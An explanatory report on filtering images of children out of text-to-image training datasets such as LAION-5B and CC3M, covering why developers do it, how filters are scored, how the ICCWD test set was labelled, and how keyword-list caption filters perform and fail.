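# Detecting images of children in AI training datasets: keyword matching, language models and vision-language models

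## Why developers look for children in training images, and how a filter is scored

Text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions, learn from millions or billions of images from the web, many of which show children. Some developers want to remove those images before training, and they need software to find them because the collections are so large. The software may use the text that accompanies an image, the image itself, or both. In every case, it misses some images of children and removes some that have no child in them. A "child" here means any depiction of a human under 18, including paintings, sculptures and bodies only partly in the frame as well as ordinary photographs.

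The raw material is an image-caption dataset, a collection of images that each come with a short text. Hardly anyone wrote those texts with AI training in mind. Most are alt text, the description that a web page's author attaches to a picture so that screen readers can read it aloud. Dataset builders run through billions of web pages and keep each picture's address together with its alt text. The best-known result is LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion pairs from the German nonprofit LAION. Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Neglected Risks*, point out that LAION kept no full copy of the images. The dataset is a list of web addresses and metadata, and anyone who trains on it has to fetch the pictures from wherever they still are. Some will be gone. When Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, downloaded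 LAION-Face in autumn 2024, they could get 34.3 million of its 50 million images. (LAION-Face is a subset of an earlier LAION collection, limited to images in which software had found a human face.)

Captions vary widely in quality. One might give a child's age and the occasion, while another might be a file name or a shop's slogan. LAION's captions had little cleaning. CC3M, a smaller set of about three million pairs, excludes pairs whose text did not fit the picture, and the remaining captions were reworked into a uniform vocabulary. Caption quality matters because a filter that uses only captions depends on whether the page's author mentioned a child.

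Checking LAION-5B by hand at one second per image would take one person about 185 years without sleep, or roughly 800 years of full-time work. A rich company could in principle hire enough people for that, but careful labelling would take more work, because one second is too short to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old and each image needs at least two people. Creţu and colleagues judge manual labelling at this scale extremely expensive, and the cost led them to label only 2,000 images by hand for their own tests on LAION-Face.

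### Why developers remove pictures of children

One reason is privacy. In 2024 Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B (fewer than 6,000 images and captions) and found 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states. A second analysis found 190 photos of children from all of Australia's states and territories. Some of the captions and web addresses contained the children's names, and many of the Brazilian images came with details of when and where they were taken. Caetano and colleagues, who report these findings, want developers to remove images of children whatever else the images show, since neither the children nor their parents agreed to this use. But the strictest version of their filter ignores cartoons and children whose faces aren't visible, on the grounds that nobody could track or profile a child from such a picture.

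The other reason is child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, which US law defines as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. People misuse image generators to make it. The IWF, a British hotline for reports of CSAM, found more AI-generated images of this kind in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Hotline counts track how much people detect and report, though, not how much exists, as noted in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, which develops free safety software for online platforms. According to Creţu and colleagues, AI-generated CSAM damages the reputation and mental health of the children depicted, causes renewed injury to survivors of earlier abuse, and obstructs investigations into real cases, where police already have to pick out children in danger from a mass of files.

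An obvious first step is to remove CSAM itself from the training data. In a December 2023 Stanford report, David Thiel identified hundreds of known abuse images through the links in LAION-5B.

That step is not enough, because image generators can combine things that appear only separately in their training data. A model trained on many pictures of penguins and many of cellos can draw a penguin playing the cello, even if no training image shows one. Creţu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the legal definition of CSAM, which has two parts: a person under 18, and sexually explicit conduct. A model may learn the first from family snapshots and the second from adult pornography, all of it lawful, and still be able to combine them. To prevent this, a developer has to remove at least one of the two from the training data. Removing either also removes CSAM, since CSAM contains both.

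Developers can remove explicit content, all people, or only children from the training images. Explicit content is hard to define, and filtering it out has not worked well so far. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, an open image generator, trained it without the images that an automatic "not safe for work" score had marked as most explicit, but researchers later showed that it could still produce sexually explicit pictures. Nichol and colleagues removed every image of a person from the training data of an earlier model, and then could not get it to draw even harmless images of people, which is a serious limitation for a general-purpose product. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children, a narrower and less ambiguous category, but the protection they measured in trained models was limited.

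This purpose also explains their broad definition of a child. A drawing poses no privacy problem, but a model can learn the shape of a child's body from a drawing or a statue as well as from a photograph. So a filter that is adequate for privacy may be too narrow for preventing abuse imagery, and a detection rate measured for one purpose does not apply to the other.

Most large developers have signed up to a recommendation to "separate depictions/representations of children from adult sexual content" in datasets for training image, video or audio generators. It appears in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) and comes from Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology. Under this recommendation, a dataset that contains adult sexual content should not contain depictions of children, but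 if a developer can keep adult sexual content out, there is no reason to remove the children.

Ten companies joined the initiative in April 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI (Polgar, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). They committed to a set of principles, and the one on training data is looser than the measure. Under it, developers agree to "address the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content, but choose their own method. Eighteen months later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reported that several leading companies had filtered training datasets for CSAM and other abusive material. It added that this "isn't enough" and that more companies needed a plan for the combination problem. The report relies on what the companies told Thorn, which did not check their claims.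 There is little public evidence of how many developers separate children from adult content, or how well they do it.

### Known abuse images, new abuse images, and any child at all

Detecting CSAM in training data involves three different tasks, and a tool for one of them is close to useless for the others.

Hash matching finds abuse images that someone has already identified. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file to identify it. Organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hotline, keep lists of hashes of confirmed CSAM, and a developer compares the hash of each image in a dataset with the list. Perceptual hashes are the useful kind because, as OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains, they still match after someone has resized, compressed or otherwise altered the file. But hash matching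 misses any image that nobody has reported yet, including every newly generated one, because the list has no entry for it.

Classifiers for new CSAM try to fill that gap. A classifier is a model that estimates how likely an image it has never seen is to be abuse material. OpenAI released the current example on 16 November 2026, free to organisations it has vetted. NCMEC helped to train and evaluate it, using access-controlled data from past cases. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how developers built a model, how well it performs and where it falls short. In the card, OpenAI covers photographs and AI-generated images separately, acknowledges weaker results on the youngest children, and states that nobody has yet tested the classifier on video. According to ROOST, this is the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST is not neutral, since it worked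 with OpenAI to connect the classifier to its own review software, but it had already complained publicly about the lack of such documentation.

Both the privacy argument and the Thorn measure require detecting images of any child. Almost all of these images are innocent, such as a toddler on a beach, a class photo, or a Victorian portrait. A CSAM classifier that works well will let them all through, so running OpenAI's classifier over a training set would do nothing about the combination problem. A child detector cannot replace a CSAM tool either, because it cannot tell an abuse image, which someone has to report to the authorities, from a beach photo, which only has to be removed from the training set.

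CSAM classifiers are also harder to study openly than child detectors. Possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries, so few researchers can assemble a test set, and the public mostly has to rely on the developer's figures. Anyone can test a child detector on ordinary web images that people have labelled by hand.

### Detection rate, false-positive rate and precision

Three numbers describe how well such a filter performs. The detection rate is the share of images of children that the filter flags; researchers also call it recall or the true positive rate. The false-positive rate is the share of images without a child that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged images that contain a child.

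The detection rate alone does not show how good a filter is. A filter that flags every image has a detection rate of 100% but leaves the developer with an empty dataset. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless images lost at a given detection rate, and Creţu and colleagues use it as a rough proxy for the damage to the finished model.

Precision is the number that people most easily misread, because it depends on the collection as well as on the filter. Call the detection rate D, the false-positive rate F, and the prevalence (the share of all images in the collection that contain a child) p. Out of every N images, p×N contain a child, and the filter correctly flags D×p×N of them. The other (1−p)×N contain no child, and the filter wrongly flags F×(1−p)×N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags, N cancels:

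precision = D×p / (D×p + F×(1−p))

Suppose a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and a developer runs it over 10,000 images, 5% of which contain a child. The filter flags 450 of the 500 images with a child and 950 of the 9,500 without one. Only 450 of the 1,400 flags are correct, so precision is about 32%. If the developer deletes every flagged image, about two-thirds of the deleted images contain no child, even though the filter classifies 90% of each kind of image correctly.

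Now keep the filter exactly as it is and change only the collection:

| Prevalence | Child images in 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |

The filter is no better in the bottom row than in the top one. Its precision changes because precision also depends on the share of images that contain a child. In one of the test sets of Creţu and colleagues, 16.9% of the images contain a child, and a "detector" that flips a coin for each image has a precision of 16.9%. Comparing two filters by precision is therefore fair only if the researchers measured both on the same images. The detection rate and the false-positive rate depend less on the collection, but they can still change. For example, a filter will wrongly flag more images in a collection full of 19-year-olds than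 in one full of landscapes, which raises F.

Percentages also make it hard to see how many images are affected. In a dataset of a billion images, 5% of which show children, the same invented filter would miss 5 million images of children and delete 95 million images without children.

OpenAI's figures for its new classifier illustrate the difference between these measures. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52%, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. This is consistent with the company's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The improvement helps the people who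 review the flags, but the figures don't show how many abusive images both tools miss.

Early users of the classifier reported their own results. At fal, a platform for generating images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These figures can't be compared directly, because fal's is a precision (the share of flags that were correct) and SafetyKit's is a detection rate (the share of actual cases that were caught), and neither can be calculated from the other. Fal's figure would also probably be lower on a service where abuse images are rarer. ROOST notes that, according to the model card, precision on real traffic can be very different from precision on a test set.

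A detection rate is also an average over the test images, so it can hide large differences between groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, draw attention to the card's results by race. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged "Black", against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. If the test images resemble those found in practice, the classifier is more likely to miss abuse of Black children. No other developer has published such figures, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether rival classifiers do any better. The detection rate of a filter that looks for any child can hide differences by age in the same way. A filter with a rate of 90% might find nearly every toddler but miss half of the sixteen-year-olds.

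## How the test images were chosen and labelled

To measure a detection rate, researchers need images that someone has already labelled correctly. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) knew of five public image collections for testing child detectors, but all five contained only pictures with visible faces, and none had the captions needed to test a caption filter. Some collections made for age estimation were unsuitable because they sort people into brackets such as 10–19 or 15–20, which mix minors and adults. The team therefore built the Image-Caption Children in the Wild Dataset (ICCWD), described in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*. Creţu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on ICCWD, later used it to test more than 20 detectors, and labelled a smaller set from LAION-Face in the same way.

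### From 2.3 million images to 10,000

The images in ICCWD come from CC3M. Google's *Conceptual Captions* lists 3,318,333 image-caption pairs in the CC3M training set. In September 2024, Kireev and colleagues could still download 2,267,817 of the images (68%).

Labelling a plain random sample would have wasted most of their effort, because probably few of the images showed children. As a rough check, they counted the captions that contained "child", "baby", "kid", "infant", "toddler", "boy", "girl" or a plural of these, and found 120,410, only 5.3% of the total. So they first ran YOLO-11, an object detector (software that marks where people, cars and other things are in a picture), which they chose because it also recognises parts of bodies and figures in cartoons or sculpture. They discarded every image in which it found no person, which left 951,217 images, 42% of the download, and drew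 10,000 of these at random. Without the filtering, they would have had to label about 24,000 images to find as many children.

However, this step left out any child that YOLO-11 missed, perhaps a tiny figure in the background. Filters that use the image probably have trouble with the same pictures, so their measured detection rates are likely to be a little too high. It is hard to tell how large this effect is. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) tested an older version, YOLOv5, on a different dataset and found that it detected 55% of people with lighter skin and 49% of people with darker skin. YOLO-11 may well do better.

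### Five rules for labelling

Two of the researchers then looked at every image. They ignored the captions, which could be wrong, and followed five rules:

1. A child is a person under 18.
2. An image gets the label "child" if it is more likely than not that at least one person in it is a child. There is no "unsure" option.
3. Only apparent age matters. The annotator judges from the picture and does not look up who the person is.
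4. Any depiction of a human can count, including sculptures, drawings and cartoon characters.
5. Poor images and partly visible bodies count too, if the annotator can recognise a child.

Most of these rules follow the law. Many jurisdictions include apparent age in their definition of CSAM, some cover fictional depictions, and legislation often makes no exception for a hidden face or a blurry picture. The third rule means the labels record how old people look. If a 17-year-old looks 20, the label is "no child", and a filter's correct detection of this person as a minor is counted as a false positive. Labelling by apparent age is reasonable for a filter meant to stop a model from learning what children look like, but less suitable for protecting privacy, where the person's real age matters.

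The two annotators labelled the first 1,000 images separately and then compared their labels. Some disagreements were slips, such as one annotator missing a child in the background, and they corrected those. Others were differences of opinion about someone's age, and if discussion did not resolve them, they marked the image as a disagreement. They labelled the remaining 9,000 images the same way. In total, they labelled 1,675 images as containing a child, 8,262 as not containing one, and 63 as disagreements.

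Kireev and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98, and conclude that the labels depend only weakly on personal opinion. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each labelled a random 17% of images "child" would agree on about 72% of all the images by chance. With 63 disagreements in 10,000 images, the observed agreement is 99.4%, so kappa is (0.994 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or 0.98. The published figure therefore matches the disagreements that remained after the two labellers had talked. It doesn't show how often they agreed beforehand, which would better measure how hard the task is.

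Other labels on CC3M images suggest that judging age is harder than 0.98 implies. Garcia and colleagues asked three crowd workers to put each person into one of five age groups, and all three agreed on only 48.8% of people. Their kappa (a version for more than two labellers) was 0.44. The comparison isn't fair, because the workers saw only a cropped picture of each person, and a worker who took a 28-year-old for 32 counted as disagreeing, though that mistake doesn't affect whether someone is a child. Still, the two ICCWD annotators were on the same team and had settled their early differences together, so any habit they shared, such as labelling teenagers as adults, would not show up as disagreement.

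### The second set, from LAION-Face

Two of the researchers again served as annotators for the 2,000 images from LAION-Face.

| | ICCWD | LAION-Face sample |
|---|---|---|
| Images labelled | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Child | 1,675 | 237 |
| No child | 8,262 | 1,748 |
| Disagreement | 63 | 15 |
| Prevalence, without disagreements | 16.9% | 11.9% |
| Every image contains | a person, according to YOLO-11 | a face, according to a face detector |
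| Captions | cleaned and partly rewritten | mostly as found on the web |

The face requirement makes this an easier test for some filters. *General Facial Representation Learning in a Visual-Linguistic Manner* (2021), which introduced LAION-Face, kept only pictures that a face detector scored above 0.9. A child seen from behind can therefore appear only if somebody else's face is in the picture. Face-based age estimators fail on such children, so an estimator's high score on LAION-Face does not carry over to ordinary web images.

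### Clean captions

*Conceptual 12M* (2021), which introduced a larger successor to CC3M, explains that CC3M's makers discarded many usable image-caption pairs to get clean captions. They also removed dates and replaced names with general words, so that "Harrison Ford" became "actor". Most captions in LAION-Face, by contrast, are only weakly connected to the face in the picture, according to *Toward High Quality Facial Representation Learning* (2023), which used the dataset to train a face model.

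Kireev and colleagues argue that scores on ICCWD are an upper bound for any filter that uses captions, because such filters will do worse on noisy text. This held for word lists, which found a smaller share of the children in the LAION-Face sample than in ICCWD, but a language model told to explain its reasoning found a larger share in LAION-Face. One possible reason is that cleaning the ICCWD captions removed clues along with the noise. For example, one ICCWD picture with a child in it has a caption about an "actor" at a premiere. The original caption presumably gave a name, from which a language model might have worked out the actor's age. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the captions may not fully explain the result.

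### How common children are

Children are much more common in ICCWD than in CC3M, its source dataset. The 16.9% prevalence applies only to the 42% of CC3M images in which YOLO-11 found a person. If the other 58% contain no children, the prevalence across CC3M is 0.42 × 0.169, or about 7%. Any images of children that YOLO-11 missed would raise this figure.

The figure also depends heavily on what counts as a child. Garcia and colleagues had 18,889 CC3M images with people, and found babies in 259 of them and children aged 3 to 14 in 1,569. Together that is less than 10%, even if no image contained both. They grouped 15-to-17-year-olds with young adults, left out images that weren't photographs, and ignored small figures. Their YOLOv5 settings also kept only 24% of the images they had downloaded. By these numbers, roughly 2% of CC3M images would show a child, compared with 7% under the broader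 definition.

Precision falls when children are rarer, so precision measured on ICCWD overstates precision on CC3M. Creţu and colleagues ran one filter over both full datasets, which allows a check. The filter flagged about 45% of the images in ICCWD, and 35% of those flags were correct. It flagged 27.2% of CC3M. If it found the same share of children there as in the test, about a quarter of those flags were correct. Precision would have dropped further, to about 17%, if the filter had flagged landscapes and empty rooms as readily as pictures of adults.

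The LAION-Face sample does not have this problem, because every image in both the sample and the full LAION-Face set contains a detected face. The filter's scores on the sample imply that it would flag 26.3% of LAION-Face, and it flagged 26.7%. But LAION-Face is itself a selection of images, and a developer working with all of LAION-5B could not use the precision measured on either set.

### How exact the scores are

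A detection rate from a sample is an estimate, and its uncertainty depends on the number of child images. For a measured rate p on n child images, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A filter that scores 92% on the LAION-Face sample has found 218 of 237 child images. The margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the filter's true rate could plausibly be 89% or 95%. On ICCWD, which has 1,675 child images, a score of 94% has a margin of only about 1 point. A two-point gap between filters on LAION-Face is a difference of about five images. Such a gap can still be meaningful if both filters were tested on the same images, because neither had an easier set, but choosing a filter on that basis alone would be unwise.

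Based on the sample, about 4.1 million of the 34.3 million downloaded LAION-Face images include a child, give or take half a million.

The formula accounts only for chance in which images were drawn. Creţu and colleagues sensibly excluded images with disputed labels from the scoring, because nobody could say what the right answer was, but these are also the hardest cases. In the worst case, which surely overstates the real effect, all of them showed children and a filter missed every one. A score of 94% on ICCWD, which had 63 such images, would then fall to about 91%, and a score of 92% on LAION-Face, which had 15, would fall to about 87%.

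LLaVA, one of the tested vision-language models, had been trained on 595,000 images from CC3M, including 1,983 that are also in the ICCWD test set. When Creţu and colleagues repeated their tests without those 1,983 images, the detection rates changed by no more than two or three points and the ranking of the filters stayed the same.

The labels in both sets give no ages, so nobody can use them to check whether a filter that finds most children also finds most sixteen-year-olds. The captions are all in English, so neither set can be used to test a filter on the many other languages in LAION-5B's captions, though Caetano and colleagues did test theirs on #PraCegoVer, a Portuguese collection. The makers of CC3M removed pornography, as Garcia and colleagues note, so ICCWD cannot be used to test how well a filter tells young-looking adults from minors in sexual images. This matters because Thorn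 recommends removing images of children specifically from datasets with adult sexual content.

### What the researchers released

Anyone can download ICCWD. For each image, Kireev and colleagues published the web address, the caption, the label, the number of people and two hashes, but not the image itself, so people in the dataset can keep their pictures out of future downloads by taking them off the web. But as links die, later researchers will test on slightly different versions of the dataset. The hashes let them check that an address still leads to the picture the annotators saw. One hash changes if the file differs at all, and the other is a perceptual hash.

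Labels that help to test a filter could also help someone collect images of children. Kireev and colleagues discuss two such risks. Someone could use the 1,675 child images to train an image generator, but they consider the added risk marginal because other public datasets contain many more. Better detectors could also make it easier to assemble larger collections. The researchers accept that this risk is real but argue that the benefit of better filters outweighs it, partly because criminals may already have such collections or could sort images by hand. Both arguments are judgements not backed by measurement, though the first is easier to accept because anyone can compare the sizes of the datasets.

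Creţu and colleagues published their code but kept the labels of the 2,000 LAION-Face images private, so that "bad actors" could not use them to check a detector of their own. This may add little protection, since the larger set of labels in ICCWD was already public and serves the same purpose. It also prevents outside researchers from verifying the LAION-Face scores or testing newer models on the same images, and Creţu and colleagues themselves complain that good benchmarks of this kind are lacking.

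## Matching captions against a list of words for children

The simplest filter checks only the captions. It compares each one with a list of words for children, such as "toddler" or "schoolgirl", and flags the image if it finds a match. This takes well under a millisecond per caption on an ordinary processor, and anyone can read the list and work out why an image was flagged. How well the filter works depends on which words are on the list and what counts as a match. Creţu and colleagues tested six filters, combining each of three lists with each of two matching algorithms.

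### Building the lists

The researchers looked up synonyms for "child" and "minor" in four dictionaries (Thesaurus, Cambridge, Collins and Merriam-Webster) and sorted the results by meaning. Some words, such as "toddler", refer only to someone underage. Many of the others are affectionate or mocking names for children that usually mean something else, such as "puppy" and "monkey". Others, such as "daughter" and "young man", can also refer to adults.

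The shortest list contains only "child" and "children", and shows how often people use the plainest word in captions for pictures of children. The 211-term list adds the unambiguous synonyms and a few ambiguous words, such as "girl", "baby" and "teen", because people use them so often for minors. The 556-term list adds all the other ambiguous words. Creţu and colleagues designed the 211-term list to keep false positives low and the 556-term list to miss as few children as possible.

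The researchers took only some of the terms from dictionaries. They added plurals, alternative spellings, emojis, and words they thought of or found on the web, such as "orphan". The longest list also has family words, such as "niece" and "grandson", and about 170 phrases for ages. These phrases cover every age from one to seventeen years, as well as ages in months, in both figures and words and with several endings each ("5-year-old", "five years old"). They make up roughly half of the terms that are in the longest list but not in the 211-term list.

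The list also includes misspellings. To find them, the researchers searched the captions of CC3M and LAION-Face for variants of "girl", "boy", "baby", "child", "kid" and their plurals. Some variants were longer strings that contain the word, such as "childrens". Others were within a Levenshtein distance of 1 or 2, which means that inserting, deleting or replacing one or two letters turns them into the word. "Chid" is one change away from "child", and "gril" is two away from "girl". With short words, this method also catches many ordinary words, such as "toy", "buy" and "body" for "boy", so someone presumably removed these from the results. Misspellings make up 96 of the 211 terms in the final list. Because they come from the same two collections as the test images, they probably fit the test sets slightly better than they would fit a new dataset.

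### Two ways to look for a word

Substring matching works on letters. The software converts the caption to lower case and checks, for each term on the list, whether its characters occur in a row anywhere in the caption. Word boundaries don't matter. With t for the lower-case caption and L for the list, the rule is:

flag the image if some term s in L is a substring of t

Whole-word matching (Creţu and colleagues call it "subword matching") works on words, in four steps:

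1. Convert the caption to lower case and replace every character that is not a letter or a digit with a space.
2. Split the result into words at the spaces.
3. Collect every run of one, two or three consecutive words. A caption of ten words has 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 such runs.
4. Treat the terms on the list in the same way, and flag the image if any run is identical to a term.

The algorithm needs the longer runs because some terms have several words. "Little one" has two, and "5-year-old" has three once the hyphens are removed. Both algorithms look for emojis as substrings instead of requiring an exact match, because an emoji can include extra characters, such as one for skin tone.

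Four captions show how the algorithms differ when they use the 556-term list:

| Caption | Substring matching | Whole-word matching |
|---|---|---|
| "celebration" | flags it, wrongly | ignores it |
| "5-year-old" | flags it | flags it |
| "whisky, 12 years old" | flags it, wrongly | flags it, wrongly |
| "112 years old" | flags it, wrongly | ignores it |

Substring matching wrongly flags "celebration" because it contains the listed word "brat", and "112 years old" because it contains "12 years old". Whole-word matching avoids both errors because it compares complete words. Both algorithms find "5-year-old", which is a listed term. Both also wrongly flag a 12-year-old whisky because neither can tell what is 12 years old, and they make the same mistake with cheeses, trees and companies.

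That last mistake is common, because "45-year-old" contains "5-year-old" and "38 years old" contains "8 years old". Substring matching handles two-digit adult ages correctly only when they end in zero, so a caption that correctly gives an adult's age is very likely to trigger the filter. Whole-word matching avoids this when the age is written in figures, but not always when it is written in words. "Sixty-five years old" ends with the words "five years old", so both algorithms flag it as the age of a small child.

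### What the lists find

Creţu and colleagues measured all six combinations on ICCWD, the set of 10,000 labelled images from CC3M. The table also gives the longest list's results on their LAION-Face sample. The two precision figures for LAION-Face follow from the other rates and the number of labelled images.

| Test set | List | Matching | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
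| ICCWD | 2 terms | whole-word | 10.6% | 0.3% | 88.1% |
| ICCWD | 2 terms | substring | 10.7% | 0.3% | 86.5% |
| ICCWD | 211 terms | whole-word | 39.5% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| ICCWD | 211 terms | substring | 40.9% | 6.9% | 54.5% |
| ICCWD | 556 terms | whole-word | 46.0% | 6.7% | 58.3% |
| ICCWD | 556 terms | substring | 57.0% | 24.7% | 31.9% |
| LAION-Face | 556 terms | whole-word | 32.5% | 4.2% | 51% |
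| LAION-Face | 556 terms | substring | 37.6% | 14.8% | 26% |

Only about one in nine images of children has a caption with the word "child" or "children", but 88% of the images with such captions do show a child. Many other captions use a different word, such as "girl", "baby" or "boy", so the 211-term list finds almost four times as many images of children, though still well under half of them.

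After that, progress is expensive. The percentages translate into these approximate numbers of ICCWD images:

| Change to the filter | More child images found | More images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 211 terms, whole-word | 480 | 270 |
| From 211 to 556 terms, whole-word | 110 | 260 |
| From whole-word to substring, 556 terms | 180 | 1,490 |

When the list grows from 2 to 211 terms, nearly two in three of the new flags are correct. Of the flags added by the next 345 terms, three in ten are correct, as expected of words chosen because they are ambiguous. Switching the long list to substring matching adds eight wrong flags for every correct one.

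Substring matching still has the highest detection rate of the six, but its extra 11 percentage points seem to come from accidental matches. That weakens the case for it, even for a developer who mainly wants to miss as few children as possible. Substring matching flags 19% of the roughly 7,700 images without a child that whole-word matching with the long list leaves unflagged, presumably because of words like "celebration". If such accidents are equally common in the captions of child images, they would add about 175 of the roughly 905 child images that whole-word matching misses, which is close to the actual gain of about 180.

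The result was similar for the LAION-Face sample. Among the images that whole-word matching had not flagged, substring matching flagged 11% of those without a child and 12 images that showed a child. A developer could have done about as well by deleting 11% of the unflagged images at random, which would have removed about 18 images of children.

One such lucky hit in ICCWD is the caption "athletes racing during the national trials at stadium", which Kireev and colleagues give as an example of a caption that does not suggest a child, though there is one in the picture. Substring matching with the 556-term list flags it because "stadium" contains "tad", an informal word for a small boy. The flag counts as correct in the scores, but the same caption would also be flagged if the picture showed only adults.

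The false positives from substring matching come mainly from short terms. With "child" and "children" alone, the choice of algorithm makes almost no difference, because few unrelated words contain "child". The long list includes "son", which is part of "season", "reason" and "person". "Person" may explain much of the 24.7% false-positive rate on ICCWD, because it is one of the general words that replaced names in CC3M, so the cleaning added it to many captions. This would also help to explain why substring matching adds 18 percentage points of false positives on ICCWD and only about 11 on LAION-Face, where captions kept their names. The published rates are totals for whole lists, so they can't confirm this. A developer could test it by removing "son" and running the filter again, or by using substring matching only for long terms.

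Whole-word matching also makes mistakes, even with ordinary terms. Kireev and colleagues give examples of ICCWD captions that contain words for children although the picture shows none. One mentions a "baby bump", which refers to a pregnant adult. Another describes a "loft with twins", where "twins" means beds. A third recommends something "that every kid should see". These examples come from a language model's false positives, but "baby", "twins" and "kid" are all on the longest word list, so whole-word matching flags the captions too.

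Counting keyword matches can give a plausible estimate of how many images in a dataset contain children even when the filter misses more than half of them, because false flags partly offset the misses. On ICCWD, the 556-term list with whole-word matching flags about 1,320 images, not far from the 1,675 that contain a child, but only about 770 of the flagged images contain one.

### Captions that never mention the child

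Even with 556 terms, whole-word matching misses 54% of the child images in ICCWD and 67.5% of those in the LAION-Face sample. Adding more synonyms would help little, since many of these captions contain no word for a child. For example, one ICCWD image includes a child, but its caption describes only a whale: "a dead-foot humpback whale washed up on the shores of beach".

Some captions suggest a child without naming one. Kireev and colleagues mention "happy family on the beach", which most readers would take to include children. Adding "family" to the list would flag this image, but it would also flag images of adult relatives whose captions contain the word. Keyword matching can't weigh "family" and "beach" together, so a word that is only weak evidence of a child must either flag every caption that contains it or be left off the list.

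Keyword matching probably misses some children more often than others. A caption is likely to mention a child who is the subject of the photo, but much less likely to mention one at the edge of the picture, in a crowd or beside somebody famous. Filtering a dataset by keywords would therefore remove many of its portraits of toddlers but leave most of its photos of street scenes and sports events with children in them.

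The detection rate is 13.5 percentage points lower on LAION-Face (32.5% against 46.0%). The LAION-Face sample is small, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, but the gap is too large for chance to explain. A more likely reason is that LAION's selection rules allowed captions containing only a person's name. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes these rules for the collection from which LAION-Face comes. LAION accepted any alt text of at least five characters if CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits an image, gave the pair a score of 0.3 or more. The caption "Emma Smith" may fit a photo of a six-year-old well enough to be accepted, but it contains no words that would appear on a list of words for children.

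LAION-Face also has fewer false positives, 4.2% against 6.7%. This fits the same explanation, because captions that rarely contain words about age will also rarely contain misleading ones.

### Captions in other languages

All of these scores are for English word lists on English captions. *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that 2.32 billion of the dataset's 5.85 billion captions are in English. The other 60% are in other languages or have no language that software could identify.

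An English list would miss nearly every child in captions written in other languages, since it contains neither the Spanish "niño" nor the German "Kind". It would also flag some images by mistake, because some English terms are also words in other languages. "Son" means "his", "her" or "its" in French and "are" in Spanish, and "tot", another term on the long list, is Dutch for "until". Whole-word matching would not prevent these errors, because these are complete words. A developer would have to identify the language of each caption and then use a list for that language.

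Lists for other languages need more than a translation of the English one. Many languages have more forms of each noun than English, with different endings for gender, number or grammatical case, and every language has its own slang and typing errors. Chinese and Japanese don't normally put spaces between words, so whole-word matching as described above would treat an entire phrase as one word. Substring matching works without spaces, but short terms can match inside unrelated words, as in English. The Chinese character 子, which can mean "child", is also the last character of the ordinary words for "chair" and "table".

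Caetano and colleagues did use Portuguese keywords with #PraCegoVer, but to find candidate test images for a filter that analyses only the picture. For each of nine themes, including children, family, school, beach and work, they drew up a list of keywords and took 500 random posts whose text contained a matching word. From these 4,500 posts, they chose by hand 701 images with identifiable children and 663 without.

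Choosing images by keyword is a sensible way to find children in a large collection without labelling all of it, but it doesn't measure how well Portuguese keywords would work as a filter. A child whose caption contained none of the keywords could not enter the sample, so nobody can count how many such children there were. Caetano and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may have introduced some bias, and they expect the variety of the images to reduce it. Themes such as "beach" and "work" probably help, since they also bring in captions that don't mention a child.

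### Keywords in the cleaning of LAION's datasets

LAION used keywords about children as early as 2021, for the narrower purpose of removing possible abuse material. According to Schuhmann, the software for LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, first used CLIP to compare each picture with a set of categories, some harmless ("selfie", "landscape") and some sexual. It tagged the picture "NSFW" (not safe for work) if the two best-fitting categories were both sexual, and "UNSURE" if only one was. LAION then dropped every picture with either tag if its text contained a word related to children or teenagers. It then used CLIP again to look for signs of minors in the images themselves, and dropped more pictures on that basis.

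An image therefore had to look sexual and have a suspicious caption before the keywords had any effect. Ordinary photos of children stayed in the dataset, as LAION intended. But the keyword step could not remove an explicit image that the tagging had missed, whatever its caption. When LAION checked 3,456 pairs from the finished dataset by hand, it found 12 NSFW images. The tagging had recognised only 4 of them and had wrongly marked 73 harmless images as NSFW. Twelve images are too few for a reliable rate, and the sample excludes whatever LAION had already dropped.

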